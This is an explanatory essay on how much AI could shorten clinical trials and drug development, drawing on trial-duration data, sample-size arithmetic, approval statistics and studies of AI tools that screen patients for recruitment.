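# How far AI can speed up research that requires experiments on people

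## Why experiments on people take time

A clinical trial is an experiment in which researchers give people a treatment, usually compare them with similar people who do not get it, and measure the difference. Almost every new medicine goes through several trials before a regulator allows its sale. Medicine has the best documented experiments on people, but other fields depend on them too. A psychologist who wants to know whether a therapy relieves depression has to treat depressed people and check on them months later. Researchers also have to wait to find out whether a diet prevents heart attacks, or whether students remember fractions taught in a new way.

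People now disagree about how long that wait has to be, because of automated research, in which AI systems do most of the thinking, planning, analysis and writing, with or without robots for the laboratory work. In 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress into 5 to 10. When Amodei told investors in November 2026 that AI could cure cancer within a decade, the German politician Karl Lauterbach and other doctors called the timeline impossible, as Constantin reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026). In the podcast episode *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, Dattani and Trefethen attribute the disagreement partly to people's backgrounds. They say some people think science is short of brilliant minds and expect hundreds of millions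 of artificial ones to transform it, while many working scientists think the problems mostly start after discovery, with toxicity, manufacturing and the expense of trials.

Amodei's essay grants that cells, animals and people run at their own speed, so a project such as a cancer cure may have an "irreducible minimum" duration however clever the researchers are. But he argues that much of the slowness of trials now comes from testing drugs that barely work, which takes huge studies. A drug that works really well might need only about a year from end to end.

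In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo replied that this conflates the chance that a drug succeeds in a trial with the time the trial takes. (Teslo was responding to an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and credits Amodei with a line about one-year trials that Patel spoke. In the interview, Amodei said that trials would go much faster, "but not infinitely fast". The objection still applies to Amodei's essay, which gives the one-year figure.) Better molecules raise the success rate, but whether they also shorten the trial depends on what takes up the time.

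### From laboratory to approval

A drug programme begins in the laboratory, where researchers choose a target in the body, find a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule on cells and animals. In the United States, the developer then sends the animal results, the manufacturing details and a plan for human testing to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers have 30 days to object. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for the public, describes the three phases of human testing that follow and gives typical sizes and lengths.

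In Phase 1, 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug over several months while researchers study its safety, what dose people can tolerate and what the drug does in the body. About 70% of drugs go on to Phase 2, where up to several hundred patients take the drug for a few months to two years. Researchers can then see the first signs of benefit and more of the side effects, but there are too few patients to establish whether the drug works. About a third of Phase 2 drugs go on to Phase 3, which is meant to confirm the benefit with a comparison strong enough to convince a regulator. This phase involves 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years. The developer then applies for approval, and monitoring continues once the drug is on sale.

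The phases run in order because researchers need Phase 1 results to choose a sensible dose for Phase 2, and it would be reckless to give a drug to 3,000 people before trying it on 200. According to Teslo, early trials are mainly for learning how a drug and a disease behave, and late ones are for validation. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human testing becomes an approved medicine, so much of the waiting is for drugs that turn out not to work.

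### What fills the calendar

Every trial has an endpoint, the outcome that researchers design it to measure, such as death, a fracture, a score on a depression scale or a value in a blood test. Some endpoints are surrogates, earlier measurements that regulators accept as predictors of the outcome patients care about. The choice of endpoint determines how long researchers must observe each participant, and it probably affects the length of a trial more than any other decision.

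*Protocol Design and Performance Benchmarks by Phase* (Getz, Smith and Kravet, 2022) uses dates from 187 trials that drug companies and their contractors completed just before the COVID-19 pandemic. The companies chose which trials to include, so the sample is not random. The average Phase 3 trial took 1,328 days from final plan to locked database, not counting the time to write the report. The table also includes the FDA's review, which averaged 11.7 months for drugs approved between 2014 and 2018, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies* (2020).

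| Stage | What happens | Average length | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Contracts, budgets, ethics approval, preparing hospitals | 166 days | Logistics and rules |
| Recruitment | Finding, screening and enrolling participants | 508 days | Logistics, and how many suitable people exist and agree |
| Treatment and follow-up after the last enrolment | The last person to join completes the study | 462 days | Biology, through the endpoint |
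| Close-out | Checking and locking the data | 57 days | Logistics |
| Analysis and report | Statistics and writing | 148 days | Thinking |
| Regulatory review | Officials examine the application | 11.7 months | Rules, and officials' thinking |

(The stages before the lock add up to less than 1,328 days, perhaps because companies did not supply every date for every trial.)

Thinking takes up little of the time in an experiment on people. Much of the thinking happens beforehand, when researchers choose the drug and design the trial, and most of the rest happens at the end. *Short-course radiation followed by mFOLFOX-6 plus avelumab for locally-advanced rectal adenocarcinoma* reports a trial of 44 patients in Lebanon and Jordan. The plan allowed 18 months for enrolment and three years to follow each patient. The first patient visit was in July 2018, the researchers expected the last in November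 2023, and they scheduled the final report for June 2024. An AI system that cleaned the data, ran the statistics and wrote the report in an afternoon would have saved seven months out of nearly six years.

Much of the time needed to start a trial goes to paperwork between organisations rather than to getting permission. CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD* (2018) reported a survey in which choosing and opening trial sites took 31.4 weeks on average, a month longer than a decade before. Respondents attributed 61% of that time to tasks such as negotiating contracts and budgets. *Analysis of Paediatric Clinical Trial Characteristics and Activity Over 23 Years* reports that trials at a French children's research centre took an average of 6.3 months to open after ethics approval, and another 4.3 months to enrol the first child. AI systems could plausibly draft and negotiate agreements much faster, but they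 would still have to wait for hospitals to respond.

Recruitment is harder to classify. A German trial of talking therapy for psychosis, *Cognitive behavioural therapy versus supportive therapy for persistent positive symptoms*, took two years for funding and preparation, then almost three for recruitment, which its organisers had to extend because too few patients at some centres were willing to consent. Each patient had nine months of therapy and 24 months of follow-up. The plan allowed 67 months from the first patient's entry to the last patient's exit. The trial did not test a drug, so there was no molecule to improve.

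Some delays come from rules, which officials can change. The FDA long expected two large trials before approval. In February 2026, two of its leaders, Prasad and Makary, made one trial plus supporting evidence the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. The change saves money and requires fewer participants, but it saves less time than one might expect because companies can run two trials at once.

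Regulators can sometimes do without an efficacy trial. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, by the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi, gives the example of biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological medicines. Laboratory comparison can often answer the remaining questions about them. But Epstein and Niazi see no substitute for a trial when an Alzheimer's drug relies on a mechanism that nobody has shown to matter in humans.

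### How many people a trial needs

Amodei's point about weak drugs has a formula behind it. Suppose researchers split people at random into two equal groups, or arms, treat one arm, and compare the average result. The number they need in each arm is roughly

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ (delta) is the true difference between the two averages that the researchers want to be able to detect, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another anyway. The first z value depends on the risk the researchers accept of seeing a difference when there is none, and is 1.96 for a 5% risk. The second depends on the chance they want of detecting the difference if it exists, and is 0.84 for an 80% chance, which is called 80% power.

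The average of n people varies by chance with variance σ²/n, so the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. An experiment can tell a real effect from luck this reliably only if δ is at least z₁ + z₂ standard errors. Setting δ = (z₁ + z₂)√(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but fairly common, σ²/δ² is 1/0.04, or 25, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84. So n is 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392 people per arm, or about 780 in all. Real trials need to enrol more because some participants leave. In the Phase 3 trials that Getz and colleagues examined, about 68% of participants finished. At that rate, if those who left gave no usable measurement, researchers would have to enrol about 1,150 people to end up with 780.

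Amodei is right that a more effective drug can be tested on far fewer people. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of δ, so doubling the effect cuts it from 392 per arm to 98. An effect of 0.8 standard deviations requires only 25 per arm.

The sample-size formula gives the number of people a trial needs, which affects recruitment, but not how long each person must take the drug before the endpoint is meaningful. If the question is whether patients are still well after two years, each patient must be followed for two years, whether the trial has 50 patients or 800.

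Safety testing also requires a minimum number of people, however well the drug works. If a side effect affects one person in a thousand, researchers who treat 100 people have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. They need to treat about 3,000 people to raise that chance to 95%.

### Waiting for events

Many important endpoints are events that either happen to a person or don't, such as a heart attack, a relapse or death. In an event-driven trial, researchers decide in advance how many events they need and stop when they have counted that many. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of events, so even thousands of participants who stay healthy add very little to it.

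A stronger drug shortens a trial that has to wait for a certain number of events. For two equal arms, that number is approximately 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)². Here z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of a false positive and a false negative, ln is the natural logarithm, and HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events with the treatment divided by the rate without it. A drug that cuts the rate by 30% has a hazard ratio of 0.7 and needs about 250 events. If 1% of untreated people have an event each year and 10,000 people join at once, the untreated half will have about 50 events a year and the treated half 35, so the trial will take almost three years. A drug that halves the rate needs only about 65 events, which would take ten or eleven months on the same assumptions.

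Researchers can also shorten a trial by enrolling more people. Twice as many participants produce events twice as fast, but someone has to recruit them, and researchers can't learn in six months whether protection lasts for three years, however many people they enroll.

Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis, the thinning of bones in later life. Fractures are infrequent and depend on falls as well as bone strength, so Phase 3 trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years. The trials are this long even though researchers have an unusually good animal model in rats, and Phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed about 84% of the time, against an average of 58% across diseases. This is fairly strong evidence that confidence in a drug does not by itself shorten the trials needed to show that it works, though we can't infer from it what would happen with a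 drug that prevented nearly every fracture.

### Fixed time and the number of drugs per year

A simple relation ties all this together:

total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + fixed time

Compressible time is the part of a research project that gets shorter when thinking or machines get faster, and fixed time is the rest. Fixed time limits how much faster the whole project can go. Amdahl's law describes the same limit for a computer program when only part of it runs faster.

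The average Phase 3 trial takes 1,328 days. If only the 462 days after the last enrolment are fixed, and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the trial would take 87 + 462 days, or about 549, which is 2.4 times faster overall. Even if AI made everything else instantaneous, the trial would still take 462 days. Recruitment may also be fixed, because people fall ill and give consent at their own pace. In that case, making the rest ten times faster would only shorten the trial to about 1,005 days, which is 1.3 times faster overall.

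"Fixed" here means fixed for a given study design under given rules. An endpoint that can be measured sooner or a different regulator would change the time required. Amodei expects AI to work on these things over time, for instance by developing animal and cell models that predict human results well enough to save rounds of testing. Each round repeats the fixed time, so a team that fails in Phase 2 and returns with a better molecule has to wait again.

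The relation describes programme duration, the calendar time one treatment takes to get from idea to approval. Throughput, the number of treatments researchers test each year, is a separate quantity, and much of Amodei's optimism depends on it. He accepts that each experiment involves an unavoidable delay but thinks "massive parallelism" may still be possible. Drugs approved between 2014 and 2018 had taken about eight and a half years on average to get from the request to begin human testing to approval. If companies started ten times as many equally good programmes in 2027 and each took that long, patients might see ten times as many new medicines in the mid-2030s, but no extra ones in 2028.

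Even that assumes there is room for the extra programmes, which would compete for the same hospitals, reviewers and eligible patients. Pearlman's *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (2026) compares the result to seven lanes of traffic at a single slow toll booth, where a faster car gets through no sooner. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* points out that the number of drugs in development has doubled while American approvals have stayed at around 50 a year, though Formation Bio is a drug developer with a commercial interest in calling trials the bottleneck. Amodei also told Patel that the pipeline "will get jammed up", and he wants approval rules rewritten for drugs whose benefit is obvious.

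More hospitals and reviewers would ease a backlog of experiments waiting for them. They help much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because those experiments have to run one after another and their durations add up.

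## Records of drug development: where the years go

For a drug that succeeds, human testing and approval usually take eight to ten years. Some of the best evidence comes from FDA review documents. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) used them to measure the time from the start of human testing to approval for 405 of the 440 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The other 35 had no usable start date, mostly because human testing began outside the United States. The median time was 8.3 years, and it stayed about the same throughout the decade.

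Individual drugs spent from under three years to more than twenty in human testing. Osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, took 984 days, and elexacaftor, part of a combination treatment for cystic fibrosis, took 1,043. Elexacaftor's maker, Vertex, had already won approval for three cystic fibrosis medicines that each took more than 2,000 days. Brown and colleagues attribute the faster fourth programme to that experience and to less uncertainty about what the regulator would want.

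They also estimated how programme length varied with regulatory factors. Drugs with accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence and confirm the benefit afterwards, reached the market about 3.0 years sooner than others (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5). Some of the work is only postponed until after approval. When companies did confirm the benefit, it took them a median of 3.2 more years, according to a former FDA official's testimony to the US Senate (*Testimony of Lowell Schiller, JD*, 2025). Drugs that needed more than one round of FDA review took 1.8 years longer. Drugs for rare diseases took 1.5 years longer, even though their trials are smaller, perhaps because patients are hard to find and researchers often have to develop a new endpoint. These are associations, and the drugs in each group may have differed in other ways.

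### Why published totals differ

Published totals range from about 8 to 30 years, mostly because they use different start and end points. Schiller gives an average of 9 years up to the application for approval, which excludes the review. *Getting pharmaceutical* (2016) counts from the start of the laboratory project and gives more than 13 years, about four of them before human testing. *From patent to patient*, by Sharpe, Hoey and colleagues, found that cancer drugs licensed in 2009–2016 took an average of 14.0 years from patent to availability on Britain's National Health Service. *Drug Discovery*, a guide by the consultancy Alacrita, cites research at Bentley University that counts from the founding scientific discovery and gives about 30 years.

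The average development time also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. A few programmes take two decades, and they raise the mean much more than the median. If three drugs take 6, 8 and 16 years, the median is 8 years and the mean is 10.

Estimates of total development time can differ even when they use the same start and end points. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug developers and sells data about them, gives a median of 10 years for 2025 in *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). But *Accelerating Drug Development*, by Smith, Hart and colleagues at IQVIA, gives a median of about 8 years for drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024. They counted the actual time each drug took to reach its first approval anywhere in the world, and they excluded COVID-19 products. They explain that broader measures of a programme may also count time spent planning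 and starting up trials.

IQVIA also revises its figures. *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) put the 2024 total at 9.3 years, but an IQVIA executive later put it at 8.9 in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A change of a few months from one year to the next therefore means little.

Another difference comes from overlap between phases. In *Drug Development*, written for the US health department, Sertkaya and Berger (2024) estimated average lengths of 27.8 months for Phase 1, 34.0 for Phase 2, 38.0 for Phase 3 and 16.2 for FDA review, including the time companies spend answering the FDA's questions. These add up to 9.7 years, but companies often start Phase 2 while Phase 1 studies are still running, on average 16.6 months after Phase 1 began. Counted from the start of each phase to the start of the next, the same programme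 takes 7.2 years.

Sertkaya and Berger had no direct data on how much the phases overlapped, so they relied on a 2016 Tufts University study. It found that Phase 1 lasted 33.1 months and Phase 2 began 19.8 months into it, and they scaled their own phase lengths by the same ratio. The Tufts phases were longer and, with the same review time, give a total of 8.1 years, close to the 8.3 years that Brown and colleagues found from actual dates.

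### Gaps between trials

Companies also leave gaps between trials, which the industry calls white space. Roland put these gaps at 17 months over a whole programme in 2024, down from a peak of 32 months in 2022. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), they grew by three months in 2025. If the 17-month figure still holds, the gaps now total about 20 months, or a sixth of IQVIA's 10-year total.

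IQVIA finds gaps between phases where Sertkaya and Berger find overlap, probably because companies run several studies in a phase. The average is 1.7 in Phase 1 and 2.7 in Phase 3 for each application to the FDA. A side study from Phase 1 can still be running after the main one has finished and before Phase 2 has started.

The executive in Applied Clinical Trials attributes the gaps to late decisions, poorly matched resources and teams that aren't ready, and thinks AI could shorten them. IQVIA sells help with these problems, but the figures support at least part of the claim. The gaps shrank by 15 months in two years, which changes in human biology can't explain. In IQVIA's data for the previous decade, reported in *Evolution of drug development* (Aitken, 2024), trials got shorter while the gaps between them grew.

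### How many drugs get through

About one drug in eight or nine that enters human testing reaches the market, though some counts are much lower. Sertkaya and Berger estimated from published studies that 60% of drugs pass Phase 1, 36% of those pass Phase 2, 66% of those pass Phase 3, and the FDA approves 88% of the drugs that pass Phase 3. Overall, 12.5% of drugs that enter human testing are approved. Only 68% of candidates in the laboratory reach human testing, so the chance of approval from the laboratory onwards is 8.5%. It ranges from 4.1% for cancer drugs to 17.8% for drugs for blood diseases.

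Aitken's data give a similar average of 11.9% for 2014–2023, but the rate fell from 24.5% in 2015 to 5.9% in 2022, then rose to 10.8% in 2023. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that the industry-wide rate did not change from 2024 to 2025.

Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* covers the same decade as Aitken and gives a success rate of only 6.7%. Most of the difference is in Phase 2, which 28% of programmes pass in Norstella's figures and 39% in Aitken's. Part of the difference may come from what each source counted. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an antibody tested against four cancers. All four programmes reach Phase 3, where three fail and one succeeds. Counting drugs gives one success out of one, while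 counting each use of the drug gives one out of four.

The fall itself is probably real, since it appears in both datasets. Citeline, the data company behind Norstella's figures, points out that drug companies now apply stricter criteria before moving a drug past Phase 1. That should have raised the success rate in later phases, but that rate fell too.

### Diseases with short and long endpoints

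Sertkaya and Berger's estimates also allow a comparison between diseases. The last column below adds up the time from the start of each phase to the start of the next, plus the time for the FDA's review.

| Disease area | Patients in an average Phase 3 trial | Length of Phase 3, months | First human test to approval, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 876 | 33.7 | 5.6 |
| Infections | 575 | 32.8 | 6.0 |
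| Hormones and metabolism | 414 | 35.6 | 6.2 |
| Heart and circulation | 1,151 | 42.0 | 7.2 |
| Brain and nervous system | 529 | 45.3 | 8.0 |
| Blood | 233 | 58.3 | 8.1 |
| Cancer | 293 | 57.7 | 8.4 |

Doctors can often tell within weeks whether an antibiotic has cleared an infection, but a cancer trial may have to wait for tumours to grow back or for patients to die. Phase 3 trials for cancer and blood diseases are the smallest in the table and also the longest. This is consistent with the idea that a trial's length depends more on its endpoint than on its number of patients. Slow recruitment may explain some of the pattern, because few people have any one type of cancer and also meet a trial's criteria.

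The numbers of patients are rough because Sertkaya and Berger averaged three databases that often disagree. For Phase 3 trials of heart drugs, the average in the FDA's database is more than nine times the average in the public trial registry. Disease categories are also hard to compare across studies. Smith and colleagues found that immunology drugs were the slowest group they examined, with a median of 9.2 years, but Sertkaya and Berger's figures for drugs that act on the immune system add up to 6.3 years.

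Development times vary more among drugs for the same disease area than between disease areas. In Smith and colleagues' data, the median development time was 7.6 years for infections and 8.1 for cancer, but a quarter of cancer drugs took less than 5.7 years and a quarter took more than 11.8. The lung cancer drug sotorasib was approved only 2.8 years after the first human dose, based on evidence that it shrank tumours.

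The mix of diseases being studied also affects the industry's average. The IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials recruited patients faster in 2025, but the average trial still got longer because more of the trials that finished recruiting were for cancer, and cancer trials are slow. According to *Pharmaceutical innovation in the 21st century*, the approval stage shrank by more than a year over three decades, to 1.2 years in 2005–2009, while human testing lengthened, partly because companies were developing more drugs for cancer and the brain. If AI leads companies to take on harder diseases, the average programme could get longer even while AI speeds up each kind of trial.

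### Eroom's law

The cost of developing a drug has risen much more steeply than the time it takes. In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, the number falls a hundredfold in sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor, adds that the trend continued through the sequencing of the human genome and the first wave of AI drug discovery.

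The essay attributes the trend mainly to the cost of trials and credits Teslo with making that case in detail. A co-founder of Regeneron, a drug company started in 1988, recalls that a trial then cost $10,000 per patient and says it can now cost $500,000. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that human testing before approval accounts for 68% of what a company spends on a successful drug, and laboratory and animal work for 7%.

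Those shares change once the accounting includes what a company spends on the many candidates that never reach patients and the cost of waiting years for a return on its money. Laboratory and animal work then accounts for 40% of the cost. This supports a rival explanation, that researchers pick the wrong targets in the body. *Getting pharmaceutical* argues that better target selection is the key to the whole problem, and the investor's essay notes that drugs are two to three times as likely to succeed when human genetic data support the way they work.

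Another reason, according to Scannell and his colleagues, is that new drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. This would also make trials more expensive, because detecting a smaller improvement takes more patients.

The explanations are compatible, and nobody has established how much each contributes. Reading DNA became vastly cheaper, yet yearly drug approvals in the United States hardly rose, which suggests that faster laboratory work is not enough by itself.

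Eroom's law describes a decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending, but the time taken to develop each drug has not risen by anything close to a hundredfold. AI could therefore reverse the decline by making drug candidates better or trials cheaper, even if each programme still took eight years.

### A baseline programme

The table below uses Sertkaya and Berger's averages for all diseases. Each row measures the time from the start of one stage to the start of the next, so the months can be added without double counting, and the rows for human testing include any gaps between trials.

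| Stage | Months | Share of total | Patients per trial | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal testing | 31.2 | 27% | – | 68% |
| Start of Phase 1 to start of Phase 2 | 16.6 | 14% | 51 | 60% |
| Start of Phase 2 to start of Phase 3 | 27.2 | 23% | 235 | 36% |
| Start of Phase 3 to application | 25.9 | 22% | 630 | 66% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 14% | – | 88% |
| **Total** | **117.1 (9.8 years)** | **100%** | | **8.5%** |

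If AI made discovery and animal testing instantaneous and changed nothing else, the programme would shrink from 117.1 months to 85.9, saving 2.6 years and making it 1.36 times faster. The speedup is similar across datasets. *Getting pharmaceutical* reports a total of 13 years, four of them before human testing, which would make the programme 1.44 times faster. IQVIA reports 10 years for human testing and review. If discovery and animal testing still took 31.2 months before that, eliminating them would make the programme 1.26 times faster.

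IQVIA's figure for 2024 suggests that gaps between trials take up 17 months of the baseline. If so, removing both these gaps and discovery would leave 5.7 years, which is 1.7 times faster than the baseline.

This saving is for a drug that succeeds, and it would be larger for a team that had to work through its failures one at a time. If a failed stage takes as long as a successful one, multiplying the length of each stage by the share of candidates that reach it gives an average of 59 months per candidate, more than half of it before human testing. At a success rate of 8.5%, the team would need about 12 candidates and 58 years for each approved drug. Instant discovery would cut this to 27 years, a 2.1-fold speedup. In practice, companies work on many candidates at once, which shortens the wait for a success and brings the speedup from instant discovery back towards 1.36-fold.

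The 31.2 months may also leave out much of the early research. Sertkaya and Berger define the stage as the time from making the compound to the first human trial, but also list the search for a target as part of it. If we count from the founding discovery, more than 20 of the 30 years in the Bentley research pass before human testing. AI might greatly shorten those years, but patients would still have to wait for the trials.

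### Time spent and time needed

These calculations assume that human testing will take as long as it does today, but the records don't show how much of that time is necessary. A company may wait six months between trials because it needs a toxicity result or because a committee meets twice a year, and the recorded dates would be the same. COVID-19 vaccines took an average of seven months from first human trial to emergency authorisation, compared with a median of 9 years and 4 months for vaccines approved in the previous five years, according to *Global Trends in R&D* (2021).

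The fastest programmes are a poor measure of what every programme could do. Sotorasib's developers had a well-understood target and a regulator willing to accept tumour shrinkage as evidence. Researchers who pick out the fastest drugs afterwards are also partly picking out the lucky ones, because a dataset of approved drugs leaves out any team that moved just as quickly with a drug that failed in Phase 3.

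Changes in drug development also take years to appear in the records. A drug approved in 2020 after the median 8.3 years entered human testing around 2012, before companies had today's AI systems. If AI halved the length of every trial that started in 2026, the effect would hardly show in the approval statistics before about 2030.

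## Studies of AI in recruitment and trial operations

Recruitment takes 508 days in the average completed Phase 3 trial, longer than any other stage. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% to 40% of cancer trials stop early because of slow recruitment. Trials that finish take 1.5 to 3 times as long to enrol their patients as planned.

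The 20% to 40% estimate is probably too high. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, cite research in which 22.7% of cancer trials ended early, 34.5% of them because of recruitment problems. That is about 8% of all cancer trials. Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, report that about 20% close early for any reason, which fits 8% better than 20% to 40%. Going by the numbers Fang and colleagues cite, about 11% of randomised trials in all fields stop for lack of participants.

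Trials lose candidates at several steps. Someone has to notice that a patient might suit a trial, check the patient's medical records against the trial's criteria, reach the patient, obtain consent, and confirm with tests that the patient qualifies. Fewer than 10% of adults with cancer join a trial, though most say they would be willing, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*. Knapen and colleagues write that hospitals check patients almost entirely against their own trials and rarely against others in the region.

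Most AI recruitment tools help check medical records. Much of the relevant information is in doctors' free-text notes, which database searches handle badly but a language model can read in seconds.

### Faster chart reading at Mass General Brigham

The best evidence that AI can speed up recruitment comes from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Ozan Unlu and colleagues randomly assigned 4,476 patients to one of two screening methods for a heart failure trial. A language model called RECTIFIER read the records of 2,242 patients, and staff briefly checked the ones it judged eligible. Staff read the records of the other 2,234. (Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment* gives the group sizes.) Both methods had the same amount of time. Callers who didn't know how a patient had been screened then phoned the eligible patients and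 invited them to join.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* reports that the AI-assisted team found 458 eligible patients, 35 of whom enrolled, while the manual team found 284, 19 of whom enrolled. In the AI-assisted group, 20.4% of all patients were found eligible and 1.6% enrolled, compared with 12.7% and 0.9% in the manual group. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports hazard ratios of 1.78 for eligibility and 1.79 for enrolment, meaning both occurred at almost 1.8 times the rate with AI.

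The eligibility result is solid, but the enrolment result is based on only 54 people. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from 1.05 to 3.2, so the true gain in enrolment could be trivial or very large.

RECTIFIER probably helped by screening more records in the time available, rather than by finding patients whom staff would have missed. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) describes an earlier test in which RECTIFIER identified 92.3% of eligible patients and staff identified 90.1%. The system cost about 11 cents per patient, compared with an estimated $34.75 for ordinary screening for a Phase 3 trial.

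Once the team knew that a patient was eligible, AI made little difference to whether the patient enrolled. About 7.6% of eligible patients in the AI group enrolled, compared with 6.7% in the other group. More than nine in ten eligible patients didn't enroll, so even perfect screening would not prevent most of the losses.

Unlu said AI could almost halve the time a trial needs for enrolment. This follows from the hazard ratio of 1.79, since enrolment would take 1/1.79, or 56%, of the usual time, but only if the hospital has a large supply of unread records. AI would not speed up enrolment in a trial that has already screened every suitable patient in the area. The heart failure trial tested a programme for putting recommended treatment into practice, which patients may agree to more quickly than an experimental drug. Unlu and two of his colleagues hold equity in an AI company, AIwithCare.

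### Emails to oncologists at Dana-Farber

Mazor and colleagues tried AI on a different step at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. They studied 20,707 patients whose tumour DNA had been sequenced. The hospital already had software that matched patients to trials of drugs for particular mutations, but a match is useful only when the patient needs a new treatment, usually because the cancer has started growing again. The researchers therefore had AI models read every new scan report and estimate whether the cancer was progressing and whether the patient would change treatment within 30 days. When both seemed likely, the system emailed the patient's oncologist a list of matching trials.

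The researchers randomly assigned two-thirds of the patients to this system and the rest to no emails. After 17 months, 2.20% of patients in the email group had enrolled in a treatment trial, compared with 2.03% in the other group. The difference of 0.18 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.58, so it could easily be due to chance.

Most of these patients didn't need a new treatment during the study, which could have hidden a real effect of the emails. But the emails also made no clear difference among the 2,127 patients whom the AI flagged as ready for a trial. In this group, 18.05% enrolled with emails and 18.50% without. The confidence interval makes it unlikely that the emails raised enrolment in this group by more than about 3 percentage points, a relative increase of about a sixth.

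The one apparent benefit was among patients who started a new treatment, of whom 27.5% in the email group consented to a trial, compared with 23.3% in the other group. But this was one of many comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference in enrolment was smaller and could also be due to chance.

Bad predictions don't seem to explain the failure. Oncologists completed a survey for 12% of the emails, and in 83% of those responses they said the patient was likely to change treatment soon or had already done so. For half of the email group, a research assistant checked each message before it went out and blocked 23%, most often because the patient had uncontrolled brain metastases or no measurable tumour. Enrolment was no higher in that half.

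In an earlier pilot, the same team found other obstacles to enrolment. Some patients had already changed treatment or decided to stay on their current one, some trials were full, and some patients failed criteria unrelated to their genes. Many oncologists at a large research hospital also know the trials in their specialty. Even without emails, nearly one in five of the flagged patients joined a trial.

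This helps explain why AI worked at Mass General Brigham but not at Dana-Farber. Mass General Brigham had eligible patients in records that nobody had time to read, and AI found them by reading the records faster. At Dana-Farber, every flagged patient already had an oncologist who knew the case, and emailing a list of trials couldn't open up a place or make a patient consent. Mazor and colleagues think the emails might help more in community hospitals, where doctors know less about the available trials.

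By current standards, the Dana-Farber models were also limited, because they didn't check patients against each trial's full criteria. TrialGPT 2.0, which Fang and colleagues built, checks the full criteria and also assesses whether a trial makes sense for the patient. They tested it from February to July 2026 on 27 cases at a University of Illinois tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss treatment. The AI contributed 69% of the trials that the board finally recommended. The number of patients with at least one recommendation rose by 90.9%, which with 27 cases must mean a rise from 11 to 21. Fang and colleagues counted recommendations, and the Dana-Farber result is a reason not to assume that the patients enrolled.

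### Accuracy and staff time

Far more studies have measured how accurately AI screens patients than how quickly trials recruit them. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, reviewed 121 studies published between January 2018 and June 2024. On average, screening tools found 91% of the eligible patients (95% confidence interval 84% to 95%). They correctly rejected an average of 74% of the ineligible ones, but the interval was so wide (33% to 94%) that this average is a poor guide to how any particular tool performs.

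The studies also have weaknesses that probably make the tools look better than they are. Of the 121, 77% used old records, and fewer than half applied the AI to an actual trial. Yin and colleagues found signs that studies with good results were more likely to be published. Because their search ended in June 2024, it missed the results of both randomised trials and most of today's models.

A few of the studies did record enrolment. One system searched records in real time for a rare and dangerous heart rhythm that some drugs cause, and monthly enrolment was 4.15 times as high as with traditional methods. In another study, a notification system raised recruitment by 10.1%. The larger gain makes sense because patients with a rare emergency are easy to miss and available only briefly. Common diseases may offer less room for improvement, although Ophthalmology Times reports that AI screening increased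 the number of patients entering trials at a retina practice by 37.5%.

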